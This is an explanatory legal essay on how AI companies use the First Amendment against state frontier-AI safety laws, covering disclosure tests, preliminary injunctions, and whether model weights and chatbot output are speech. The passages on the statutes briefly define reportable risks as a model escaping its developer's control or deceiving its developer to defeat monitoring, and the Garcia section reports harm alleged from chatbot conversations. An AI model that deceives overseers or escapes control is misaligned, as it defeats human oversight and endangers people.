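# Constitutional lawsuits by AI companies against safety rules, and how to judge which rules are exposed

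## How companies use the Constitution against regulation, and the tests courts apply

In the United States, a company can argue in court that a law violates the Constitution and ask the court to stop officials from enforcing it. Companies most often invoke the First Amendment, which forbids the government from abridging "the freedom of speech". Tobacco companies, drug makers and data brokers have brought such suits for decades, with mixed results. Since December 2025, xAI, the artificial intelligence company founded by Elon Musk, has sued California, Colorado and Minnesota over their AI laws.

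AI safety rules differ in what they require. A disclosure rule requires a developer to publish information or report it to an agency. A testing rule requires a developer to evaluate a model, have it audited or get it approved. An output rule limits or dictates what a model may produce. A rule's exposure is the likelihood that a court will block all or part of it. Exposure depends on the rule's drafting and purpose, and on which of four legal tests the judge chooses. Courts developed these tests in disputes unrelated to AI.

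### Suing the official who enforces the law

States are largely immune from suit in federal court, so a company normally sues the official who would enforce the law, usually the attorney general. The suit names him "in his official capacity", meaning the company seeks an order against his office and no money from him personally. Such suits go back to *Ex parte Young* (1908), in which the Supreme Court let a federal court stop Minnesota's attorney general from enforcing railroad rates. The First Amendment mentions only Congress, but the Fourteenth extends its limits to the states.

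A company can sue without first breaking the law and waiting for a fine. In 2025, for example, Texas passed a law requiring a warning on any food or drink that contains one of 44 listed ingredients. The warning must say that authorities in Australia, Canada, the European Union or the United Kingdom do not recommend the ingredient for human consumption. Four trade associations sued Attorney General Ken Paxton. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, in its *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), barred him from enforcing the requirement almost eleven months before it was to take effect. The statute remains law, and the order protects only the associations and their members, which is one reason companies like to sue through trade groups.

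A plaintiff can bring a facial challenge, which attacks a law in all or most of its applications, or an as-applied challenge, which attacks only the law's use against that plaintiff.

### How companies came to have speech rights

For a long time advertising had no constitutional protection. In *Valentine v. Chrestensen* (1942), the owner of a retired Navy submarine wanted to hand out leaflets in New York advertising paid tours. The city banned commercial handbills, so he printed a protest against its dock department on the back. The Supreme Court still ruled against him, holding that the Constitution did not restrict government regulation of "purely commercial advertising".

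The Court changed course in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), in which consumers challenged Virginia's ban on pharmacists advertising prescription drug prices. The Court held for the first time that the First Amendment protects even purely commercial speech, which proposes or closely concerns a commercial transaction. Its main reason was the value of the information to buyers. Two years later, in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti*, the Court added that speech on a public question does not lose its protection because the speaker is a corporation.

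In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corp. v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court created an intermediate test for limits on commercial speech and used it to strike down a New York advertising ban by eight votes to one. During the 1973 fuel shortage, the state's utility regulator had ordered electric companies to stop all advertising that promoted the use of electricity, and it kept the ban after the shortage eased. The Court distinguished commercial speech from a utility's direct comments on public issues, which have full protection. A company could not get full protection for an ordinary advertisement by linking its product to a current debate, because, the Court observed, most products have some connection to the environment, the economy or health.

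New York had silenced a company, but many regulations, including most of the AI laws now in force, require companies to speak. The Constitution limits those regulations too. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that a state could not force schoolchildren to salute the flag, and it has been suspicious of compelled speech, meaning speech the government orders, ever since. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985), the Court considered whether to apply that suspicion to a requirement that a lawyer's advertisement disclose fee terms.

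Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Columbus, advertised in 36 Ohio newspapers for clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. The ad included a drawing of the device, some legal advice and a promise that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but it did not mention that they might still owe court costs. Ohio reprimanded him for the drawing, the advice and the omission. The Supreme Court threw out the reprimand for the drawing and the advice because the state had no good reason to suppress accurate content. It upheld the reprimand for the omission because Ohio had only required him to provide "somewhat more information" than he wanted to, and his constitutional interest in withholding a fact about his own services was "minimal".

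### The four tests

| Test | When courts use it | Who must show what | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based rules, including most compelled speech outside commerce | The government: a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule | The rule falls |
| Central Hudson test | Limits on commercial speech, and some compelled commercial disclosures | The government: a substantial interest, directly advanced, by a rule no more extensive than necessary | Mixed |
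| Zauderer review | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | The government: a reasonable link to its interest, and no undue burden | The rule stands |
| Rational-basis review | Rules that touch no protected right | The challenger: no reasonable link to any legitimate aim | The rule stands |

Courts start with strict scrutiny for any content-based rule, meaning one that applies because of what someone says. They are even more hostile to a rule that is also viewpoint-based, meaning it favours one opinion over another. An order to say something specific counts as content-based because it changes what the speaker would otherwise have said. A content-based rule is "presumptively unconstitutional", and the state must prove both that its interest is compelling and that the rule fits that interest closely. Judges begin to doubt the state's stated interest if the law regulates some speakers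 but leaves out others who pose the same problem. The state's case is also weaker if it had alternatives, above all if the government could deliver the message itself. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) reports that laws "rarely survive" strict scrutiny in practice.

The Central Hudson test has four parts. A court first checks that the speech concerns a lawful activity and is not misleading, because otherwise the First Amendment does not protect it as commercial speech. The state must then name a substantial interest and show that the rule directly advances that interest and is not more extensive than necessary.

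New York's advertising ban shows how the parts of the test work separately. The regulator offered two interests, saving energy and keeping electricity rates fair, and the Court accepted both as substantial. The fair-rates justification failed on the third part because its link to advertising was too speculative. The link between advertising and saving energy was direct enough, since Central Hudson would hardly have fought the ban unless it thought that advertising sold electricity. The energy justification failed only on the fourth part, because the ban covered all promotion, even of heat pumps and other equipment that might reduce energy use, and the regulator had not shown that a narrower rule would be inadequate. The Court suggested milder measures, such as requiring advertisements to include information about efficiency and cost. Later decisions have relaxed the fourth part somewhat and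 look for a "reasonable fit" between ends and means, so a state need not prove that it chose the mildest possible measure.

Zauderer review is much easier for the state to satisfy. A court upholds a required disclosure of purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and not "unjustified or unduly burdensome". The Court added in a footnote that a disclosure requirement does not fail merely because the state could reach its goal another way, or because it addresses only part of the problem. Ohio did not have to survey the public to prove that people confuse "fees" with "costs", because the risk was obvious.

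Rational-basis review applies when a law regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally, if at all. The challenger bears the burden and has very little chance of meeting it, because a court will uphold the law if it has any reasonable link to a legitimate aim, whether or not the legislature had that link in mind. States therefore try hard to present their rules as regulating conduct. The Congressional Research Service cautions in *Assessing Commercial Disclosure* that the line between speech and conduct is difficult to draw, and that the Supreme Court has not often relied on this distinction to uphold a law against a First Amendment challenge.

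### What counts as factual and uncontroversial

Most of the argument over disclosure rules is about which ones get Zauderer review. *Regulating Commercial Speech* (Congressional Digest, 2026) describes compelled commercial disclosures as occupying "an uneasy and shifting space" in First Amendment law. Much of that uncertainty comes from two disputes.

One question is whether the lenient test applies only to rules that prevent deception. Zauderer's advertisement was misleading without the missing fact, and the Court tied its holding to the state's interest in "preventing deception of consumers". The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which files briefs on the side of business, argues that the holding should be limited to that interest. It quotes a 2014 dissent by Judge Janice Rogers Brown, who thought that a state may demand a correction only because it could have banned the deceptive advertisement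 outright. On this view, a health warning on an honest advertisement must meet a stricter test.

Most appeals courts disagree. In *American Beverage Association v. City and County of San Francisco* (2019), the Ninth Circuit applied *Zauderer* to a health warning and cited decisions from three other circuits that had also used it where there was no deception. The Ninth Circuit covers California and eight other western states, so its view matters a great deal for AI companies. The reasoning in *Zauderer* also gives this side a decent argument, because a seller's interest in hiding a true fact about its product is just as slight when the rule's purpose is health. Yet one of the eleven judges in the San Francisco case, Jacqueline Nguyen, refused to extend the test beyond false, deceptive or misleading speech. The Supreme Court has never settled the point, but it may soon. Morgan (2026) reported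 that in June 2026 the justices asked for the federal government's view on *PhRMA v. O'Day*, a petition about compelled reporting by drug makers.

The other dispute concerns the word "uncontroversial", which received little separate attention before the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), known as NIFLA. The case involved two notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centers, which try to dissuade women from having abortions. Licensed centers had to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, and give a phone number. Unlicensed centers had to say that they had no medical license.

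Nobody claimed that the first notice was false, but the Court refused to apply Zauderer, by five votes to four, because the notice did not concern the centers' own services and because its subject was abortion, "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Stenz (2019), in *The Demise of Zauderer*, points out that other courts had until then treated "factual and uncontroversial" as a question of accuracy alone. After NIFLA, a true statement can be too controversial for the lenient test.

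The second notice failed even assuming that Zauderer applied. California had to prove that the notice addressed a harm that was "potentially real not purely hypothetical", but it had no evidence that women mistook the centers for licensed clinics. The notice was also burdensome because it had to appear in every advertisement, in as many as 13 languages in some counties. This part of the opinion is relevant to legislatures that write rules against dangers that have not yet materialised, as several AI laws do.

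NIFLA's reach is uncertain, partly because the majority said it did not question "health and safety warnings long considered permissible". In the San Francisco case, the Ninth Circuit took this to mean that health and safety warnings in general remain lawful. Judge Sandra Ikuta, writing separately, took it to protect only warnings with a long history. Courts also disagree about what makes a topic controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold contrast a 2019 decision that upheld a notice about cell-phone radiation, because it did not drag retailers into "a heated political controversy", with later ones that struck down cancer warnings about glyphosate and acrylamide because scientists disagreed about the risk. The later decisions are worse for regulators, since scientists disagree to some extent about almost any new risk.

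Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are distinguishing facts about how a product works from statements that the product is harmful, though no doctrine yet states that distinction. On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but blocked mandatory reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360, *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). The ruling looks broadly consistent with that distinction, because the permitted reports call for the least judgment.

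Judges also disagree about when to apply the Central Hudson test. Some turn to it after a disclosure fails to qualify for Zauderer, and others start with it. But strict scrutiny applies if the disclosure is not commercial speech, and courts differ over how far commercial speech extends beyond advertisements. In xAI's suit over California's training-data law, the trial judge found that the disclosure was commercial speech but applied the Central Hudson test.

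### The early ruling that often decides the matter

A constitutional case can take years to reach a final judgment. The company therefore asks at the outset for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops enforcement while the case is still being decided. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008) gives the standard list of what it must establish:

1. It is likely to win in the end.
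2. It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
3. The balance of hardships favours it.
4. The order is in the public interest.

In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training because it endangered whales and dolphins. The lower courts had held that a "possibility" of irreparable harm was enough for an injunction. The Supreme Court called an injunction an "extraordinary remedy" and required that harm be likely. It ruled for the Navy because national defense outweighed any harm the plaintiffs could show, and it did not decide who was right about the underlying law.

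Speech cases rarely go that way. Courts hold that losing First Amendment freedoms, even briefly, is irreparable harm in itself, and that the public has no interest in the enforcement of an unconstitutional law. Once the Texas court had found that the trade associations would probably win on free speech, it covered the other three factors in barely a page. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on the first factor, the likelihood of winning, which the judge has to assess early, often before either side has gathered much evidence. A lack of evidence tends to hurt the side that carries the burden, which is the state under three of the four tests.

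The early ruling also has consequences that a later one cannot undo. A company that has to publish its information before trial cannot make it secret again by winning. An injunction can leave the state without the law's intended protection for years. Because the losing side can appeal at once, much of the important precedent comes from this stage. Both NIFLA and the San Francisco case were appeals over preliminary injunctions.

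A company may get what it wanted even when a judge refuses to grant a preliminary injunction. San Francisco passed its ordinance on soda advertisements in June 2015. The trial judge found it probably constitutional and denied the injunction, but put the ordinance on hold during the appeal. The full appeals panel ruled for the industry in January 2019, three and a half years after the ordinance passed. By then the ordinance had still not taken effect, and there had been no trial. A ruling on a preliminary injunction is only a prediction of how the case will end, however, and the justices in NIFLA expressly left California free to come back with better evidence about unlicensed centers.

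### One drink label under each test

Suppose a state orders soda makers to print this sentence across a tenth of the label on every can: "Drinking beverages with added sugar(s) contributes to obesity, diabetes, and tooth decay." The law exempts fruit juice and milk drinks. Both the wording and that exemption come from a San Francisco ordinance, though the ordinance applied to advertisements and exempted containers.

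Under rational-basis review the state wins easily, because a legislator could reasonably believe that the sentence will lead some people to drink less soda, and nobody has to prove that it does. It is hard to persuade a court to apply that test, though, because a printed sentence is plainly speech. The city did not dispute that in the San Francisco case.

Under Zauderer review the state probably wins, if it has good evidence for the sentence. The court would consider whether the sentence is accurate, whether it is controversial and how much of a burden it imposes. The exemption for juice and the possibility of a public health campaign would not matter. San Francisco lost on burden because it had required its warning to fill a fifth of each advertisement, although a study its own expert cited had found a warning half that size effective. A warning that fills a tenth of the can avoids that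 mistake, but it might not satisfy every judge. Judge Morgan Christen and Chief Judge Sidney Thomas thought the city had failed to show that the sentence was purely factual.

The outcome is doubtful under the Central Hudson test. Public health is a substantial interest, but the state would need evidence that the label changes what people know or buy. It could point to the study in the San Francisco record, which linked the warning to better understanding and possibly to fewer purchases. Under this test, however, the soda makers can also ask why the state did not simply buy its own advertisements. That argument helped defeat the Texas warning. The court accepted the state's interest in healthier food but found that the label burdened speech more than necessary, because Texas had neither tried an advertising campaign nor shown that one would fail. Texas had a weaker case than our imaginary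 state, because its warning reported the views of foreign regulators rather than an established risk. The dispute has since moved to the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, where the Washington Legal Foundation's brief in *American Beverage Association v. Paxton* (2026) supports the industry.

Under strict scrutiny, a court would almost certainly strike down the label. The state must explain why sugar in soda needs a warning and sugar in juice does not, and the fact that it could run a public campaign instead is nearly enough to defeat the law. In NIFLA, California said that it had already tried advertising and that many eligible women had still not enrolled in its programs. The Court replied that a "tepid response" does not prove that advertising is inadequate, and that perhaps the state had not spent enough.

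The can, the warning sentence and the science are the same whichever test a court applies. But the exemption for juice and the unused advertising budget, which are irrelevant under Zauderer, may be enough to invalidate the rule under strict scrutiny, so lawyers on both sides spend many pages arguing over the choice of test. That choice does not always decide the case. San Francisco persuaded the Ninth Circuit to apply the lenient Zauderer test but still lost because its warning box was too large, whereas the Fifth Circuit upheld far larger graphic warnings on cigarettes under the same test in *R.J. Reynolds v. FDA* (2024).

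## First step: decide whether the rule regulates speech, conduct or a product

A warning on a soda can is clearly speech. AI safety laws are harder to classify because a single statute may require a developer to publish one document, send another to an agency, keep its own promises and hire an auditor. Courts assess these requirements separately and can block one while leaving the others in force. California's and New York's laws on advanced AI models both have a severability clause, which preserves the rest of the law if a court strikes down a part. Anyone judging a law's exposure therefore has to consider each requirement separately.

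### Four questions to ask of each clause

1. Does the clause order the company to tell the public something? If so, it compels speech, and the main argument will be over whether the lenient Zauderer review applies.
2. Does it order a report to an agency? The company still has to write something it might prefer not to write, but it does not have to address the public. States compare such reports to tax returns and accident reports.
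3. Does it stop the company, or its model, from saying something? The outcome then depends heavily on the state's reason.
4. Does it require or forbid an action, such as running a test or securing a file? Rational-basis review is the normal test, unless the company can show that the action is itself a form of expression.

The First Amendment scholar Eugene Volokh said on a Lawfare podcast that once the First Amendment covers something, the first question is usually whether the government restricts it because of what it communicates or for unrelated reasons. A city that bans loudspeakers at night does so for reasons unrelated to what they broadcast. A ban on chatbots discussing suicide with teenagers is motivated by what the words convey, so it is content-based.

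If the state's reason for a rule is unrelated to the message, courts use a middle test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for burning his draft card. The state needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the rule must burden speech no more than that interest requires. The test resembles the one from *Central Hudson*, and states often pass it.

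Courts do not have to accept a legislature's description of what a law regulates. New York once allowed shops to charge more for credit cards than for cash but did not let them call the difference a surcharge. The state defended this as ordinary price regulation. In *Expressions Hair Design v. Schneiderman* (2017), the Supreme Court held that the law regulated speech because it controlled how shops described their prices without limiting the prices themselves.

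### What the three frontier laws require

Three states have comprehensive safety laws for the most advanced models. California passed the first, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), in 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and a much-changed version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats most of California's wording. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a common regulatory template.

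All three laws apply to a "frontier model", a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The laws address "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

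| Duty, and who has it | California | New York | Illinois | What the clause regulates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and review it yearly (large developers) | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | Public speech |
| Follow that framework (large developers) | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | Conduct |
| Publish a transparency report by the time of each release (all frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments) | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | No separate start date; summaries must be machine-readable | Public speech |
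| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use (large developers) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same, but the state must agree to another schedule | The same as New York | Report to an agency |
| Report critical safety incidents (all frontier developers) | Within 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Report to an agency |
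| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk (all) or about following the framework (large developers) | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | No separate start date | Restriction on speech |
| File a statement of ownership and contacts, and pay a share of the state's costs (large developers) | No such duty | By January 1, 2027; renew every two years | By January 1, 2027; renew every year | Report to an agency, as a condition of operating |
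| Hire an independent auditor each year (large developers) | No such duty | No such duty | From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as large, if later | Conduct |
| Publish a summary of the audit and a redacted copy (large developers) | No such duty | No such duty | Within 30 days of receiving it | Public speech |
| Protect employees who report dangers (all; large developers also need an anonymous channel) | Since January 1, 2026 | No such duty in the act | No separate start date | Mostly conduct |

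The duties in the SB 315 rows without a separate start date begin when the act takes effect, at the start of 2027. One requires a large developer's transparency report to summarise the developer's assessments under its safety framework, but Illinois law doesn't require any developer to have a framework until 2028.

Many of the rules in the table require companies to write things down, and California chose that approach deliberately. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, explains that lawmakers who act early may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave people unprotected. SB 53 therefore relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, which officials can then check. This interferes less with engineering than a mandatory technical standard would, but it gives companies a better First Amendment argument because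 the state has to compel speech to get its evidence.

Several clauses fit more than one category. The framework clause orders a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a plan on ten subjects, such as how it sets danger thresholds and secures unreleased models. The developer chooses the thresholds, but the state can fine it for breaking its own plan. California can argue that the published plan is a record of safety work, which is conduct. A developer can answer that the state is forcing it to express opinions about speculative dangers. Those arguments, which belong to the analysis of risk assessments and safety plans, concern only the duty to write and publish. A fine for skipping a promised security measure punishes a failure to act, whether or not the plan itself counts as speech.

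The duties to report incidents are easier to separate from public debate. A "critical safety incident" includes the theft of a model or a loss of control over one, if injury results, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. All three states exempt the incident reports from public-records laws, although officials may share them with other parts of government. A court could still call such a report compelled speech, but the company would have difficulty arguing that the state had forced it to deliver a message to the public.

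The ban on false statements is the only clause in the table that directly forbids speech. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so the state can easily defend punishing a false safety claim in a sales brochure. But an executive's essay on whether AI threatens humanity is not obviously commercial, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. The three laws reduce this problem by exempting good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

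New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current filing. The required information is routine: names, addresses, major owners and contact people. This is business registration if a model is a product, but if a model is speech, a developer can argue that the filing is a precondition for speaking, like a license. Neither statute, however, expressly lets officials reject a developer because they dislike its model. New York has already opened registration, and its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

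Illinois's audit requirement departs most from the template. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that no other state had required frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and reporting duties, and assesses its internal controls. A court could block publication of the findings, which is speech, and leave the audit in place, because hiring the auditor and giving it access to files are conduct.

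It also matters who faces a penalty under a statute and whether an agency can add to the duties. Smaller frontier developers have duties under all three laws, but the main civil penalties apply only to large ones. Those penalties are up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois. A smaller developer may therefore have trouble showing that it faces a real threat of enforcement. New York's new office may consider further reporting or publication requirements by regulation, so a clause that is harmless today could become the basis for a more exposed rule.

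### Whether code and model weights are speech

Classifying a clause as a regulation of conduct assumes that building and releasing a model is conduct. Developers dispute this, and their best precedents come from lawsuits over encryption in the 1990s, when the federal government required a license to export strong encryption software and treated posting it online as export.

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley and wanted to publish its source code, the text that programmers write before a computer translates it into machine instructions. The government required a license. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It held that the licensing scheme was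 a prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission before publication, and that it gave officials too much discretion. The panel expressed no view on object code, the translated form that machines run. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, so it is not binding precedent, though lawyers still quote it. The government loosened its rules before the court made a new decision.

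*Junger v. Daley* (2000) remains binding in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because people use it to share ideas about programming. Because code also performs tasks, the court did not apply strict scrutiny. It sent the case back to the trial judge with instructions to use the O'Brien test.

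A year later, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) showed that that protection can be weak. Eric Corley's hacker magazine had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks the copy protection on DVDs, and the film studios obtained an order against him under federal copyright law. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, agreed that computer code can be speech but upheld the order, including a ban on linking to copies elsewhere, because the law targeted the program's capacity to unlock a disc and not the information it gave a reader.

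The same court had gone further in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000). The defendants sold software called Recurrence, which told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, and their advertising urged customers to obey it without second-guessing. The court held that the defendants had to register as trading advisers and that the First Amendment did not bar this requirement. It reasoned that customers were supposed to follow the signals mechanically, so the signals did not inform anybody's thinking. That reasoning fits an AI agent that places trades or runs commands much better than it fits a chatbot whose user reads and evaluates its answers.

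None of these cases involved model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. The comparison with the source code in *Bernstein* and *Junger* is weak, because no programmer wrote the weights and hardly anyone can read an idea in them. SB 53 defines a weight by its function, as a number that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". But researchers do study published weights and learn from them, and speech keeps its protection even when few people understand it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes only that the First Amendment may provide some protection for a model's algorithms or outputs. Even if a court calls weights speech, the state has a good defense under *Corley* when a rule targets what a model can do. A rule against publishing research about weights would be much more exposed.

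### What Moody settled about editorial choice

Developers can also cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) to argue that a rule regulates speech. Florida and Texas had limited the power of large social media platforms to remove, rank or label users' posts. The Supreme Court returned both cases to the lower courts because a facial challenge requires analysing a law's full range of applications, and they had not done so. But the majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards, as a newspaper editor does.

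Barthold extends this to AI companies in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that a developer makes editorial choices when it selects training data, sets the goals of alignment training and designs guardrails. The America First Policy Institute reads the same decision as mostly avoiding the First Amendment question. It argues that the state may restrict a digital product or service in any way the law allows for its physical counterpart.

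Barthold is right that the majority said a good deal about editing, although Justice Samuel Alito dismissed that discussion as nonbinding. But it is difficult to extend the discussion from feeds to AI models. The majority expressly declined to address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour and apply none of the platform's own standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wondered whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool work out what that means. Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, raised a similar doubt about algorithms whose decisions even their creators cannot explain.

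The editorial argument is therefore strongest when a developer has a written policy, such as barring its chatbot from endorsing political candidates, and a state orders the opposite. It is weaker for an individual answer that nobody at the company anticipated or would defend.

### Whose speech a chatbot's answer might be

The law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson made the best-known argument for protecting AI output as speech in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They rely on the rights of developers who shape a model's output, users who want to read it, and users who write their own work with the model's help. They do not claim that software itself has rights.

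The readers' rights are the hardest for a state to dismiss, because they do not require a speaker with constitutional rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing. The American addressees had First Amendment rights to assert even though the foreign governments did not. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, likewise concludes that many chatbot outputs are protected speech.

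Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that a company whose system can produce almost any text does not intend any particular output, so the output communicates no human's message. *Lamont* does not fully rebut this, because people wrote the propaganda in that case, even if they lacked rights in the United States. His argument is weaker when a user directs the model closely, since a novelist who has a chatbot redraft a chapter ten times surely means what the final version says.

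The opposing camp also argues that a harmful chatbot is a defective product, which does not depend on finding a speaker. Courts have long had to decide when information counts as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit would not let them sue the publisher under product liability law. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart much like a compass. A chatbot can resemble either the book or a chart, depending on what the user asks it to do.

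### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A court first had the chance to choose between these views in a Florida lawsuit. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

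The company asked the judge to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. It cited earlier decisions rejecting suits against musicians, film-makers and game companies over suicides or violence, and argued that a new technology should not change the result. It relied mainly on its users' right to receive the chatbots' speech, so it did not have to show that the company itself had meant anything by the words.

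In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its chatbot to video games and social media without explaining why words that a language model strings together are expression. She also cited Barrett's doubts in *Moody*. Conway allowed the product claims to the extent that they challenged the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas in the conversations.

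The ruling decided less than its reputation suggests. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the case can continue. Conway did not hold that chatbot output falls outside the First Amendment, and Lyons says she "punted". The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court could review her order, and a trial judge's order does not bind other courts. The most useful part of the ruling for a regulator is its separation of design from ideas, because a rule on age checks can survive even if chatbot output is speech.

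### Why the dispute matters more for the next round of laws

Whether a chatbot's answers are speech mostly doesn't matter for SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. No clause in the three laws dictates what a model may say, and a safety framework is the developer's own speech either way. The laws' definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from information publicly available in similar form elsewhere.

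California is now considering rules of a different kind. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the state passed laws in September 2026 on outside verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors. On November 18 the state published recommendations that go much further. According to the Governor of California's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI to design successor systems.

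If a model is a product, most of these proposals would regulate conduct, and a developer would have few First Amendment arguments against them. If a court treats weights or outputs as speech, the same shutdown order would silence a speaker and cut off millions of readers. California would then have to rely on *Corley* and show that it acted because of what the model was doing. That would be fairly easy if the model had broken into another company's computers, but much harder if officials objected to its answers. A baseline standard would regulate conduct if it required developers to protect weights from theft, but it would be an output rule if it specified which answers were acceptable.

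## What the tobacco cases show about warnings and advertising limits

Once a court decides that a clause regulates speech, it must still decide whether the state's reasons justify the clause. Tobacco cases provide the longest record of courts making that second decision. Since the 1990s, cigarette makers have challenged advertising limits and mandatory printed warnings, even though governments had decades of medical evidence to support them.

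### Massachusetts's limits on outdoor advertising

In 1999 the attorney general of Massachusetts banned outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of a school or public playground. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2001). A federal statute already barred states from regulating cigarette advertising this way, so the Court applied the First Amendment to the ban only for cigars and smokeless tobacco.

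The Court applied the Central Hudson test. Nobody disputed the state's interest in keeping children away from tobacco, and the Court accepted evidence that advertising increases demand among the young. The ban failed the last part of the test because it reached too far. The companies calculated that the ban and ordinary zoning limits together closed 87 to 91 percent of Boston, Worcester and Springfield to their advertising. The attorney general disputed the figure but conceded that the reach was substantial. He had copied the 1,000-foot distance from an earlier Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation without working out its effect in a dense city. The ban also covered small signs, even inside a shop if people could see them from the street, so some shops had no way to tell passers-by that they sold tobacco. Adults may lawfully buy tobacco, and the Court would not let the state cut them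 off from truthful information to protect children.

Another rule required indoor advertisements near schools to hang at least five feet above the floor. The Court struck that down too, noting that children can look up and see higher ads. But it upheld a requirement to keep tobacco products out of customers' reach, because the state was controlling access to a product for reasons unrelated to any message. (Massachusetts lost a separate case over ingredient lists, *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, on property grounds.) If a state wants to protect children from a chatbot, age checks resemble the rule keeping tobacco out of reach, while a limit that changes what every adult can read is closer to the billboard ban.

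### The first graphic warnings, 2009 to 2012

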